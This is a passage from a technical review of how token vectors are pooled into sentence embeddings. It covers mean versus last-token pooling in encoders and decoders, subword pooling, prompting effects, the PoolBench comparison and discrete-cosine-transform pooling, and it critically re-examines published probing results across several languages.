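and "man bites dog" gives exactly the same result. The two averages differ only if the effect of a role depends on the word that fills it. Unequal attention is one way to achieve this. If the other tokens take more information from the subject than from the object, the average contains more of "dog" in one sentence and more of "man" in the other.

Trained transformers must do something of this kind, because probes can detect swapped words from their mean-pooled vectors.

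### Which features dominate an average

Tehenan and colleagues tried to identify the features that dominate a mean-pooled sentence embedding. They first described each token vector as a sum of a few reusable components:

xₜ ≈ z[t,1]·d₁ + z[t,2]·d₂ + … + z[t,K]·d_K

The vectors d₁ to d_K are the same for all tokens, and z[t,k] is the strength of component k in token t. Most strengths are zero, and the researchers aimed for five active components per token. Training adjusts the components so that the sum reproduces the token vector and a classifier can predict the token's part of speech and grammatical relation from the strengths. A further loss term trains the same components to reproduce the word's vector from before the first layer, which helps separate the word itself from the effect of its context.

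Because averaging only adds and divides, the sentence embedding s is a sum of the same components, each with its average strength z̄[k]. Tehenan and colleagues define the contribution of component k as

a[k] = z̄[k] × (d_k·s)

A component contributes a lot if it is strong on average and points in the same direction as the whole embedding. If the components reproduce s exactly, the contributions add up to s·s, the squared length of the embedding. For example, if d₁ = (1, 0) has average strength 2 and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) has average strength 1, the embedding is (2.6, 0.8) and the contributions are 5.2 and 2.2. They add up to 7.4, so the first component accounts for 70% of the squared length. A contribution can be negative if a component partly cancels others.

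The English sentences came from the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts. The researchers trained components for multilingual E5 and two other models, but analysed pooling only in MiniLM, with 64 components. A few components contributed much more than the rest. Components that responded mainly to numerals or to adjectives had little influence. Among parts of speech, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most and punctuation far less. Among grammatical relations, the root (the top word of the dependency tree), subjects and objects contributed most.

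The ranking of grammatical relations is the weaker of the two results. MiniLM's linear 64-component versions reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of at most 0.82 for parts of speech but only 0.42 for grammatical relations. Multilingual E5's best scores were similar, at 0.81 and 0.42. (The detailed results call this model E5-base, but the main text calls it E5-large.) If the components often fail to identify a subject, they can't precisely measure how much subjects contribute.

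Frequency probably also affects both rankings. The method divides a component's contribution among word classes according to how often each class activates it, which favours common classes such as nouns. Frequency can't be the only factor, since punctuation is common too.

A property can contribute only 1% of an embedding's squared length and still be easy for a probe to read, if nothing else interferes with that direction. Tehenan and colleagues trained their probes on single tokens, not on pooled vectors, so their analysis shows which words shape the average most but not whether tense or tree depth remains readable after pooling. They also found that probes had difficulty reading a token's position from its vector in all three models. If averages of these vectors preserve word order, they probably do so more through grammatical relations than through position.

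### Pooling the pieces of a word

Pooling matters even within words, because tokenizers split many of them into pieces. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) tested nine ways of combining these pieces in mBERT and XLM-R, across nine languages. mBERT's tokenizer splits 14% of words in their English data but 67% in Finnish, where endings carry much of the grammar, such as the case ending "-ssa" in "talossa" ("in the house"). Using the last piece instead of the first raised accuracy on the case of Finnish nouns from 33.0% to 90.7% in mBERT and from 49.6% to 94.4% in XLM-R. The gap was largest in the lower layers, before attention had carried much information between the pieces. The last piece gave higher accuracy than the first on every grammatical task except the case of Arabic nouns, where the first was about three points better. The best method on these tasks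 learned a weight for each piece and gave the last piece the highest weight in more than 80% of words. Averaging all the tokens of a sentence includes the endings, but it gives heavily split words more influence on the sentence embedding, because a word in four pieces is counted four times.

### The start marker in encoders

Attention can carry information from every token to an encoder's start marker, but it does so reliably only if training rewards it, as LaBSE's does. mBERT's training used the marker only to judge whether two passages belonged together, which does not require identifying individual words. This fits the near-zero word-content scores of mBERT's marker.

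A newer result may have the same cause. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information in English posts from Twitter and Reddit. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen rhetorical question scores higher than a randomly chosen informational one, so 0.5 is chance. The start marker of ModernBERT, a recent English encoder, reached at best 0.65 on Twitter and 0.70 on Reddit. The last token of much larger decoder models reached about 0.8 with the same type of probe. The paper did not test other ways of pooling ModernBERT's tokens, so the gap could come from the marker, the encoder or its size.

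### Last token or mean in decoder models

In a decoder, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, but training shapes it mainly to predict the next token. After "The dogs barked.", the vector at the full stop helps to predict how the next sentence begins, which may require little information about the dogs. The mean includes every word, but most of the vectors it averages were computed without access to later words.

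Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, compared the two rules mathematically. They asked how much the embedding can change when the input vector of one token changes slightly, and derived an upper limit for each rule:

- Last token: ‖∂yₙ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ K × A[n,i]
- Mean: ‖∂ȳ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ K × (A[1,i] + A[2,i] + … + A[n,i]) / n

Here vᵢ is the input vector of token i, yₙ is the final vector of the last token, and ȳ is the mean of all the final vectors. K is a constant that typically grows with the number of layers. A[j,i] measures how much token i can influence token j through all the layers. It is zero if i comes after j, and for each j its values add up to 1 over all i.

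The limit for last-token pooling depends on a single value, A[n,i], which can shrink quickly as layers are added. The limit for mean pooling combines the influence of token i on every token, so Ding and colleagues argue that averaging preserves information better.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the formulas alone. Under both rules, the limits for all input tokens add up to K, so pooling changes only how K is divided among them. For example, suppose a sentence has three tokens, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and nothing else happens in a layer. The table gives the limits as shares of K.

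| Layers and pooling | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One layer, mean | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, last token | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, mean | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In this example, mean pooling favours the first token even more than last-token pooling does. Ding and colleagues illustrate the decay with a case in which, after many layers, all influence comes from the first token. In that case, the mean's limit for every later token also falls to zero.

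Real attention weights are not equal, and with other attention patterns the mean may have the higher limit. These are only upper limits, so a high limit doesn't guarantee a strong effect. The derivation also treats the attention weights as constants, although in a real model they change with the input.

Ding and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence for the mean. They tested three decoder models on seven English search datasets, and the mean scored higher than the last token in all 21 comparisons. On SciFact, where the task is to find scientific abstracts that support or refute a claim, Mistral-7B scored 42.1 out of 100 with the mean and 0.35 with the last token. They also ran a similarity test on longer texts made by joining several sentences. The last token's scores fell sharply as the texts got longer, while the mean's were more stable.

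They also measured how much scores drop when the averaged tokens cannot attend to the text after them. They gave the model each text twice and averaged only the tokens in the second copy, which can attend to the whole first copy. The average score on four English similarity tests was 68.0, and it fell to 54.3 when they blocked attention from the second copy to the first.

### The effect of a prompt

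A prompt can change which of the two pooling rules performs better. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) placed each text inside a sentence ending "belongs to the following cluster". The next word should then name the text's topic, so the vector used to predict it has to reflect that topic. The table gives average clustering scores, in per cent, over 21 English datasets for models without further training.

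| Model | Mean | Mean with prompt | Last token | Last token with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.8 | 45.3 | 33.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4 | 45.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.8 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8 | 40.3 | 28.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3 | 35.4 | 26.7 | 44.1 |

In four of the five models, adding the prompt raised last-token pooling from well below mean pooling to slightly or clearly above it. The results for mean pooling hardly changed. Roth and colleagues suggest that the words of the prompt, which are the same for every text, make the averages more similar and cancel any benefit.

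The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. In Llama-3.2-1B, last-token pooling stayed at 32.8% with a command placed before the text and fell to 30.8% with a question about the right cluster. Fine-tuning the same model on sentences paired with rewritten versions nearly removed the difference between mean and last-token pooling, which reached 52.7% and 53.9%, respectively.

Prompts also help less on long texts. In Ding and colleagues' tests with Gemma 2 9B, a prompt asking for a text's meaning in one word made last-token pooling beat mean pooling on two of four English search tasks when they cut texts to 512 tokens, but on only one when they allowed up to 8,192 tokens.

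None of these tests measured grammar. A prompt about topic may make tense or grammatical number harder to read from the last token, since neither helps identify a text's cluster. Researchers who probe a prompted model therefore need to report the prompt along with the layer and the pooling rule.

### Nineteen pooling methods compared

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 19 pooling methods, 17 concepts and three decoder models. The concepts include academic tone, toxicity, planning, hedging and causation. The texts are in English, and most are passages of 300 to 500 tokens, much longer than the sentences in the standard probing tasks. One method was supposed to select tokens by grammatical relation, but a fault in the parsing step made it identical to mean pooling, so only 18 are distinct.

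The table gives the average AUROC across all concepts for some of the methods. Hierarchical pooling is one of several methods based on windows of tokens.

| Pooling | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
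| Maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first token scores at chance because it is the same start marker in every passage and can't attend to anything after it. The other methods in the table have similar scores. The last token scores higher than the mean in Llama and lower in Gemma and Mistral. Agarwal chose each model's layer by its mean-pooling score, which may slightly favor the mean, though the rankings were very similar at the other layers tested.

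Pooling made a larger difference on some concepts than on average. On six concepts, all but the weakest methods scored above 0.90, so pooling could make little difference there. On concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and politeness, hierarchical pooling beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. Even so, pooling mattered less than how the direction representing a concept was computed. Changing that method shifted the average by up to 0.15, while replacing the last token with hierarchical pooling shifted it by 0.016.

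PoolBench provides little evidence about grammar. Its hardest concepts include causation, contrast and negation, which are the closest to the standard linguistic tasks. Causation averaged 0.39 and contrast 0.41, both well below chance, but Agarwal describes the scores on the hardest concepts as near chance and concludes that the models don't represent them clearly at the chosen layer.

A flaw in the test could produce such scores. For these concepts, the negative examples are copies of the positive ones with words such as "because" removed. If a passage is in the test set and its near-copy is in the training set, the probe has learned the opposite label for almost the same text, which would push its answers in the wrong direction under any pooling rule. Keeping both copies in the same set would show whether the models lack this information.

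### Where in the text the evidence lies

Yao and colleagues compared last-token and mean pooling at every layer of two large decoders, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They first used a simple probe that scores each text by its position along the line between the average representations of rhetorical and informational questions. In the early layers, both pooling methods gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token was generally better, at about 0.8. Trained linear probes using the last token reached 0.85 to 0.90 on Twitter and 0.80 to 0.85 on Reddit, and mean pooling never did better.

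The input format may have helped last-token pooling, because each Twitter example is an earlier tweet followed by the question, which puts the relevant words at the end. In the middle layers, averaging only the last five or ten tokens, or only the question, worked about as well as using the last token. These alternatives were less stable and often worse on Reddit, where the question can come anywhere in the paragraph. But the Reddit test set has only 484 examples, so small differences between layers on it are not very reliable.

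Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared last-token and mean pooling for truth and sentiment in three decoder models, using English data. For true and false answers to questions, last-token pooling had an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969, and mean pooling scored 0.007 to 0.016 lower. For positive and negative reviews, mean pooling scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher, but none of these gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because it is spread over the whole review. An answer may become false only at its final word, which the vectors of earlier words in a decoder can't reflect.

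They also report that maximum pooling lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. Their method differed from maximum pooling in recurrent encoders. They trained the probe on last tokens, scored every token with it and kept the highest score. The drop shows that a probe trained on last tokens works poorly on other tokens. A probe trained on max-pooled vectors might do better.

There is much less evidence on syntax in decoders. Acevedo and colleagues got better matches from concatenating the last six token vectors than from an average. But concatenation gives six times as many numbers and preserves token order, so their result doesn't show how well the last token works alone.

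For languages other than English, Aravapalli and colleagues used only mean pooling, so the rising sentence-length curves they found in decoders could depend on the pooling rule. Running the same probes on the last token would be an easy way to test this.

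## Cosine coefficients as a way of pooling

An average gives every word the same weight, so with fixed word vectors it contains nothing about word order. One remedy is to add sums whose weights change along the sentence. *Efficient Sentence Embedding using Discrete Cosine Transform* (Almarwani, Aldarmaki and Diab, 2019) takes these weights from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard technique in image compression and speech recognition. The method needs no training and takes hardly any longer than averaging. *Discrete Cosine Transform as Universal Sentence Encoder* (Almarwani and Diab, 2021) tests it on the X-Probe tasks in English, Spanish, French, German and Russian. Both papers probe pooled fastText word vectors.

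### How the coefficients work

The method treats each dimension of the word vectors as a signal that varies along the sentence. With vectors of 300 numbers, a sentence of N words gives 300 signals, each N numbers long. For one signal v[0], v[1], …, v[N−1], the coefficients are

c[0] = √(1/N) × (v[0] + v[1] + … + v[N−1])

c[k] = √(2/N) × (v[0]·cos(0.5πk/N) + v[1]·cos(1.5πk/N) + … + v[N−1]·cos((N−0.5)πk/N))

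for k from 1 to N−1. In a sentence of four words, the cosines for coefficient 1 are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. Multiplying them by √(2/4) gives the second row of this table of weights.

| Coefficient | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

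Coefficient 1 subtracts the end of the sentence from its start, and coefficient 2 subtracts the middle from the two ends. Suppose that in one dimension "dogs", "chase", "small" and "cats" have the values 4, 0, 1 and 2. Coefficient 0 is 3.5 for both "dogs chase small cats" and "small cats chase dogs", but coefficient 1 is 1.04 for the first and −1.42 for the second.

All N coefficients are enough to rebuild the signal exactly. To get a vector of fixed length, Almarwani and colleagues keep only the first few coefficients of every signal and concatenate them. Two coefficients per signal give a sentence embedding of 600 numbers, and five give 1,500. If a sentence has fewer words than the number of coefficients kept, they add zero vectors at the end.

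The coefficients depend on the positions of words, not their grammatical roles. In a three-word sentence, the weights for coefficient 1 are 0.71, 0 and −0.71. "Dog bites man" therefore gives 0.71 × (dog − man), and "man bites dog" gives the same vector with the opposite sign. Almarwani and colleagues point out that "man bitten by dog" means the same as "dog bites man" but gets a vector closer to that of "man bites dog", because "man" comes first and "dog" last in both.

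The direction of the transform matters too. In the same year, Kayal and Tsatsaronis ran it along the entries of each word vector instead of along the sentence. Their version had an F1 score of 59.8 on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, compared with 71.7 for Almarwani and colleagues' version and 68.3 for a plain average. The order of the 300 entries in a word vector is arbitrary, so a wave along them has no obvious meaning.

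### The first coefficient is a rescaled average

Since the average is the sum divided by N, the first formula can also be written as

c[0] = √N × average

Coefficient 0 points in the same direction as the average and differs only in size. It is three times as large for nine words and five times as large for 25. (The 2021 paper prints √(2/N) for every coefficient, which would multiply coefficient 0 by a further constant of √2.)

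Replacing the average with coefficient 0 should therefore make little difference, apart from what a probe can learn from the vector's magnitude. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the ten original English tasks. The first column is from Conneau and colleagues (2018), who averaged fastText vectors, and the others are from Almarwani and colleagues.

| Task | Average (2018) | Average (2019) | Coefficient 0 | First two | First seven |
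|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 64.1 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 82.1 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 |
| Bigram shift | 50.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 52.3 | 62.6 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 36.4 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 43.1 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
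| Odd man out | 54.2 | 50.4 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| Coordination inversion | 54.8 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 70.6 |

Coefficient 0 scores within 2.5 points of the 2018 average on nine of the ten tasks. On the tenth, Length, it scores 32 points higher.

On the X-Probe data, coefficient 0 appears to help with word content as well as length, and by a similar amount in every language.

| Language | Length, average | Length, coefficient 0 | Word content, average | Word content, coefficient 0 |
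|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.3 | 89.0 | 27.0 | 66.7 |
| Spanish | 59.9 | 89.6 | 25.4 | 64.8 |
| French | 57.9 | 93.7 | 27.1 | 68.6 |
| German | 53.4 | 88.8 | 29.3 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 54.4 | 89.7 | 36.3 | 67.5 |

These two gains probably have different causes.

### How length gets into the size of the vector

Almarwani and colleagues attribute the gain on length to the scaling factor, which shrinks the vectors of long sentences less than averaging does. Adi and colleagues showed that averages already carry some information about length because they shrink as sentences grow. That shrinkage alone would not reveal length in coefficient 0, however. In the idealised case where the average shrinks as 1/√N, multiplying by √N cancels the shrinkage exactly, and coefficient 0 has about the same size for every sentence.

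The high scores make sense if word vectors have something in common. Suppose a probe can find weights w for which w·x is close to 1 for every word vector x. These weights give about 1 for the average of the word vectors, whatever the sentence length. For coefficient 0 they give about √N, where N is the number of words, so the result is about 3 for nine words, 4 for 16 and 5 for 25. The probe can then recover the length from a single weighted sum.

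Neither cosine paper checks for such a shared component, so this explanation is an inference from the scores. Subtracting the mean word vector from every word vector before pooling could test it. If the explanation is right, most of the advantage on length should disappear.

In an older paper, Conneau and colleagues mention in a footnote that summing the word vectors gave similar results to averaging them. This doesn't fit, because a sum grows with N and should reveal length at least as clearly as coefficient 0 does. The footnote gives no figures for individual tasks, and it may refer only to the general pattern.

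### Why word content seems to improve

Rescaling should not add information about which words a sentence contains. A linear probe for word content computes one score per candidate word and picks the word with the highest score. If the probe has no added constants, multiplying the sentence embedding by √N multiplies every score by √N, so the same word still has the highest score. Weights that work well on averages would therefore work equally well on coefficient 0.

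The X-Probe gain of about 40 points in English therefore probably comes from how the probe was trained. Almarwani and Diab used the same small network, with 50 hidden units, for every task, even though word content has 1,000 classes. Conneau and colleagues had found that logistic regression consistently beat a network on this task, and a plain average reached 91.6% with logistic regression.

The scale of the input can affect how quickly a network learns. For a sentence of 20 words, the average is about 4.5 times smaller than coefficient 0, so the network needs larger weights to produce the same output. Adam, the training algorithm used here, changes each weight in steps whose size depends little on the scale of the input. Larger weights therefore take more steps to reach, and training may stop before the weights are large enough.

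The scores for additional coefficients support this explanation. In English, word-content accuracy falls from 66.7% with coefficient 0 to 59.1% with the first five coefficients. The longer vector contains coefficient 0 unchanged, so it can't contain less information about the words. Almarwani and colleagues saw the same decline in 2019 and described it as a trade-off between surface and deeper properties. A simpler explanation is that the extra inputs make the probe harder to train.

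Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) showed in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* that rescaling can also change the results of other comparisons. On a sentence-similarity test, standardising the embeddings raised the correlation between averaged GloVe word vectors and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.62, while several more elaborate encoders did not improve. They recommend trying each encoder with and without normalisation. In the cosine experiments, scaling every sentence embedding to length one would have made the average and coefficient 0 identical, which would have isolated the effect of size.

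### What the later coefficients add in five languages

A fairer test of the method compares coefficient 0 with the first five coefficients, since only those after coefficient 0 depend on word order. The table shows this comparison on the X-Probe data, with coefficient 0 to the left of the arrow and the first five to the right.

| Task | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
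| Bigram shift | 55.0 → 55.6 | 54.5 → 55.8 | 54.7 → 56.5 | 54.2 → 56.5 | 56.8 → 58.5 |
| Tree depth | 45.2 → 50.5 | 48.5 → 53.5 | 47.7 → 52.2 | 42.0 → 47.4 | 39.2 → 40.5 |
| Tense | 89.2 → 92.2 | 96.0 → 96.5 | 94.1 → 96.0 | 94.7 → 95.9 | 86.4 → 90.4 |
| Subject number | 77.4 → 82.3 | 86.7 → 90.8 | 88.6 → 92.8 | 75.8 → 79.3 | 70.4 → 73.1 |
| Object number | 69.7 → 74.9 | 79.2 → 85.7 | 78.5 → 88.1 | 68.7 → 71.9 | 63.8 → 65.1 |
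| Odd man out | 50.9 → 50.4 | 52.0 → 53.1 | 48.9 → 49.4 | 50.5 → 50.0 | 52.9 → 53.1 |
| Coordination inversion | 74.2 → 87.2 | 68.1 → 85.8 | 71.1 → 89.6 | 74.3 → 94.1 | 60.8 → 84.3 |

Scores on tree depth rise by about five points in every language except Russian, where they rise by little more than one. Coefficient 0 had already gained about four to seven points over the average on this task, although it contains no information about word order. Sentence length may explain that earlier gain. Ravishankar and colleagues balanced tree depth within bands of sentence length, but longer sentences within a band may still tend to have deeper trees.

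The number tasks also improve in every language. This is plausible because a noun's position helps indicate whether it is the subject or the object, and coefficient 1 weights earlier and later nouns differently. The gains are smaller in Russian, which fits its freer word order. Almarwani and Diab also mention word order as a possible reason for the weaker Russian results.

The averages in this experiment also help explain the original X-Probe results, which lacked a word-vector baseline. On subject number, plain averages score 76.5% in English, 86.4% in Spanish and 88.5% in French. The advantage of Spanish and French was therefore already present in the words, so it need not have come from mapping an encoder from English.

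For Russian, the same baseline scores 70.5%, and none of the mapped encoders scores above 61%. The loss looked much larger in the comparison with RuSentEval, where averaged vectors scored 95.0%, but most of that gap must come from differences in test sets, probes and word vectors. On the same sentences, the gap is about nine points, and part of it may still come from the different probes.

### Why bigram shift barely moves

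Bigram shift swaps two neighbouring words, and the first few coefficients give neighbours almost the same weight. In a 20-word sentence, the weights for coefficient 1 run from 0.32 to −0.32, but neighbouring weights differ by at most 0.05. Even for coefficient 4, the largest difference between neighbours is about 0.20. Swapping the first and last words, by contrast, changes each word's weight in coefficient 1 by 0.63.

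Using more coefficients improved accuracy on the original English data, where it reached 62.6% with seven. On X-Probe, Almarwani and Diab stopped at five because they saw no further improvement with more.

On X-Probe, averaging should score 50% if half the sentences have a swap, but it scores 54% to 56%, depending on the language. Ravishankar and colleagues' convolutional encoders, which did poorly on almost everything, scored within about a point of averaging in all five languages. This suggests that the two classes are slightly unequal in size and that the chance level is around 55%, or 57% in Russian. Five coefficients score only one or two points above that level.

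### A likely flaw in coordination inversion

The largest gains are on coordination inversion, the task of detecting whether two joined clauses have been swapped. In German, accuracy rises from 74.3% to 94.1%. Coefficient 1 alone raises it to 90.0%, and it adds at least ten points in each of the other four languages. This makes sense because swapping two clauses moves many words from one end of the sentence to the other.

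But the baseline is also too high here. If only the order of the two clauses changes, an average should score 50%, as it nearly does on the original English data. On X-Probe, it scores 73.5% in English and 74.3% in German. The mean-pooled convolutional encoders scored between 50% and 52% in every language, so unequal classes don't explain this.

The likely cause is that the program that swapped the clauses also changed something else. Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues, who built their tasks in the same way, report problems with capital letters and punctuation in the inverted sentences. Their filters caught only some of the errors, and they suspect that stray punctuation sometimes revealed the inversion. For example, if a program turned "Berlin fell and the army surrendered" into "The army surrendered and berlin fell", the lower-case "berlin" would still be a clue after averaging. The X-Probe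 files may have the same fault. This is an inference, but it would explain how a method that ignores word order scores 74% on a test of word order.

It also casts doubt on the gain from the later coefficients, because a probe that has rough information about each word's position can more easily detect a misplaced comma or capital letter. The German score of 94.1% is well above the 85% that crowd workers achieved on the original English task, which suggests the probe is using clues other than the logic of the sentence. Trained encoders may have relied on them too. X-Probe's recurrent and attention encoders scored 73% or 74% in English, almost the same as the average.

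The original English task offers better evidence because the average scores close to chance and Conneau and colleagues balanced the lengths of the clauses. Coefficient 0 scored 55.0%, the first two coefficients 70.4% and the first four 72.0%. A recurrent network trained on translation had reached 75.4% with maximum pooling. Cosine coefficients thus recovered most of that network's advantage over the average on this task, without any training beyond the word vectors.

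### The effect of longer vectors

Five coefficients give the probe five times as many numbers as an average does, and extra numbers can raise accuracy on their own. When Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych averaged word vectors of increasing size, scores on six practical tasks rose with the size. At equal size, two well-known sentence encoders had little or no advantage over the averages. Almarwani and colleagues acknowledge that more coefficients give the classifier more weights to learn, but discuss this only as a risk of overfitting.

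Neither cosine paper includes a control for vector length. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing embeddings of the same size with the same word vectors, classifier and settings. When they used a random matrix to expand an averaged embedding from 300 numbers to 4,096, its score on the top constituents task rose by nearly nine points. Almarwani and colleagues gained 11 points on the same task by going from coefficient 0 alone to the first seven coefficients, which together have 2,100 numbers. The two experiments used different probes and word vectors, so it's hard to say how much of the cosine gain a random expansion would match.

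Vector length can't explain the gains on bigram shift or the original version of coordination inversion, because multiplying an average by a random matrix gives the same numbers for every order of the words, however long the resulting vector is. It is less clear whether vector length explains the gains on tree depth, tense and number. Shuffling each sentence before computing the same five coefficients would be a useful control, because it keeps the vector length but removes the word order.

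On practical tasks, the later coefficients clearly improved only question classification, where accuracy rose from 84.8% with coefficient 0 to 89.8% with the first three. English questions often begin with a word such as "who" or "where", and coefficient 1 gives that word a large weight. Accuracy on film-review sentiment stayed around 78%.

### Finding translations

Almarwani and Diab also tested whether cosine coefficients help match translations. They pooled word vectors into sentence vectors for one million translated sentence pairs, learned a mapping from one language's vectors to the other's, and applied it to new sentences. They then counted how often the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation. The table gives this accuracy in per cent for retrieval into English with ready-made fastText vectors.

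| Language | Average | Coefficient 0 | First two | First three | First four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.7 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| German | 51.8 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| Russian | 45.2 | 52.8 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Czech | 41.9 | 42.5 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Finnish | 40.5 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| Latvian | 21.3 | 40.1 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 60.2 |

Two coefficients did better than one in all six languages. The same was true for retrieval from English into the other languages and for retrieval between German and Spanish, a pair for which the mappings had used no direct translations.

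The most striking gain over averaging is 39 points, in Latvian, but almost half of it comes from coefficient 0, which is a rescaled average. Nearest neighbours are found here by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so the rescaling can only have affected how the mapping was learned. Without normalisation, coefficient 0 gives longer sentences more influence on the mapping than averaging does. This may have helped in Latvian and Russian, but it brought little or no benefit in the other four languages.

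Better word vectors made a larger difference than better pooling. With fastText vectors trained on news text similar to the test sentences, the plain average found 83.0% of the English translations of Spanish sentences, more than any cosine version of the ready-made vectors. Almarwani and Diab also pooled the last layer of mBERT. Its average score over six directions between English, Spanish and German rose from 90.4% with mean pooling to 91.8% with two coefficients, while four coefficients were hardly better than the mean. With the news-trained fastText vectors, two coefficients scored about 3.5 points more than the plain average. mBERT may gain less because its token vectors already contain some information about word order, though a score above 90% also leaves less room to improve.

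### Filtering token vectors by frequency

Cosine pooling keeps the slowest waves along a sentence. Other research uses the same transform to study which waves carry which kind of information. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) applied it to the token vectors of English BERT, one dimension at a time. They set the coefficients outside a chosen band to zero and reversed the transform to get a filtered vector for each token. A linear probe then predicted a label from each filtered vector, so the method involves no pooling.

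The cosine for coefficient k completes k/2 cycles over the text, so in a 512-token input each cycle spans 1,024/k tokens. The five bands are as follows.

| Band | Coefficients | Tokens per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or more |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 |
| Middle | 9–33 | 31–114 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 |

The paper gives periods a quarter as long, apparently because of a mistake in converting coefficients to tokens. The mistake affects the paper's labels but not its experiments. The band it assigns to single words covers patterns of up to eight tokens.

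The high band was the best band for predicting parts of speech, though slightly worse than the unfiltered vectors. The middle band was best for dialogue acts, such as apologising or hedging, and about as good as the unfiltered vectors. The low band was best for the topic of a newsgroup post, where it beat the unfiltered vectors by a wide margin.

The topic result comes close to showing the effect of mean pooling. If a filter keeps only coefficient 0, reversing the transform gives every token the average of the whole text. The unfiltered probe predicts a post's topic from one token at a time, while the low-band probe uses something like the average of the whole post.

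Tamkin and colleagues also built such filters into BERT. They divided the 768 dimensions of its last layer into five groups, gave each group a different band and trained the model further. Compared with an unmodified BERT given the same additional training, topic accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0% and dialogue-act accuracy from 47.1% to 54.0%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%.

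*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) replaced the fixed bands with a learned filter. Each coefficient gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is trained together with the linear classifier. On the newsgroup task, the learned filter scored 72.1%, compared with 71.2% for the fixed low band and 41.3% for unfiltered vectors. For parts of speech, it scored 95.9%, only 0.1 points above the unfiltered vectors but 5.2 above the best fixed band. The filter here kept mainly high frequencies but also some low ones, so the wider context seems to help even with labelling single words.

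They then applied the method to mBERT in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six languages.

| Task | Unfiltered | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Whether an answer fits a question | 62.9 | 67.1 |
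| Sentiment | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| Product category | 27.1 | 37.2 |
| Inference | 44.1 | 56.3 |

On the three tasks that label individual tokens, filtering hardly changed accuracy, and the filters kept much of the spectrum. The other four tasks need information from the whole text, and their filters kept mostly low frequencies. The filters for any two languages overlapped by 94% to 98%, even for pairs as different as English and Japanese. Some of that overlap is expected, because filters that keep most frequencies resemble one another in any language. All the results come from one model and from languages with plenty of data.

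These filters help explain which tasks cosine pooling suits. In a sentence of 20 tokens, coefficient 4, the fastest of the first five, completes a cycle every ten tokens. The first five coefficients therefore leave out the faster patterns, which are the most useful for parts of speech and which swapping neighbouring words would disturb the most.

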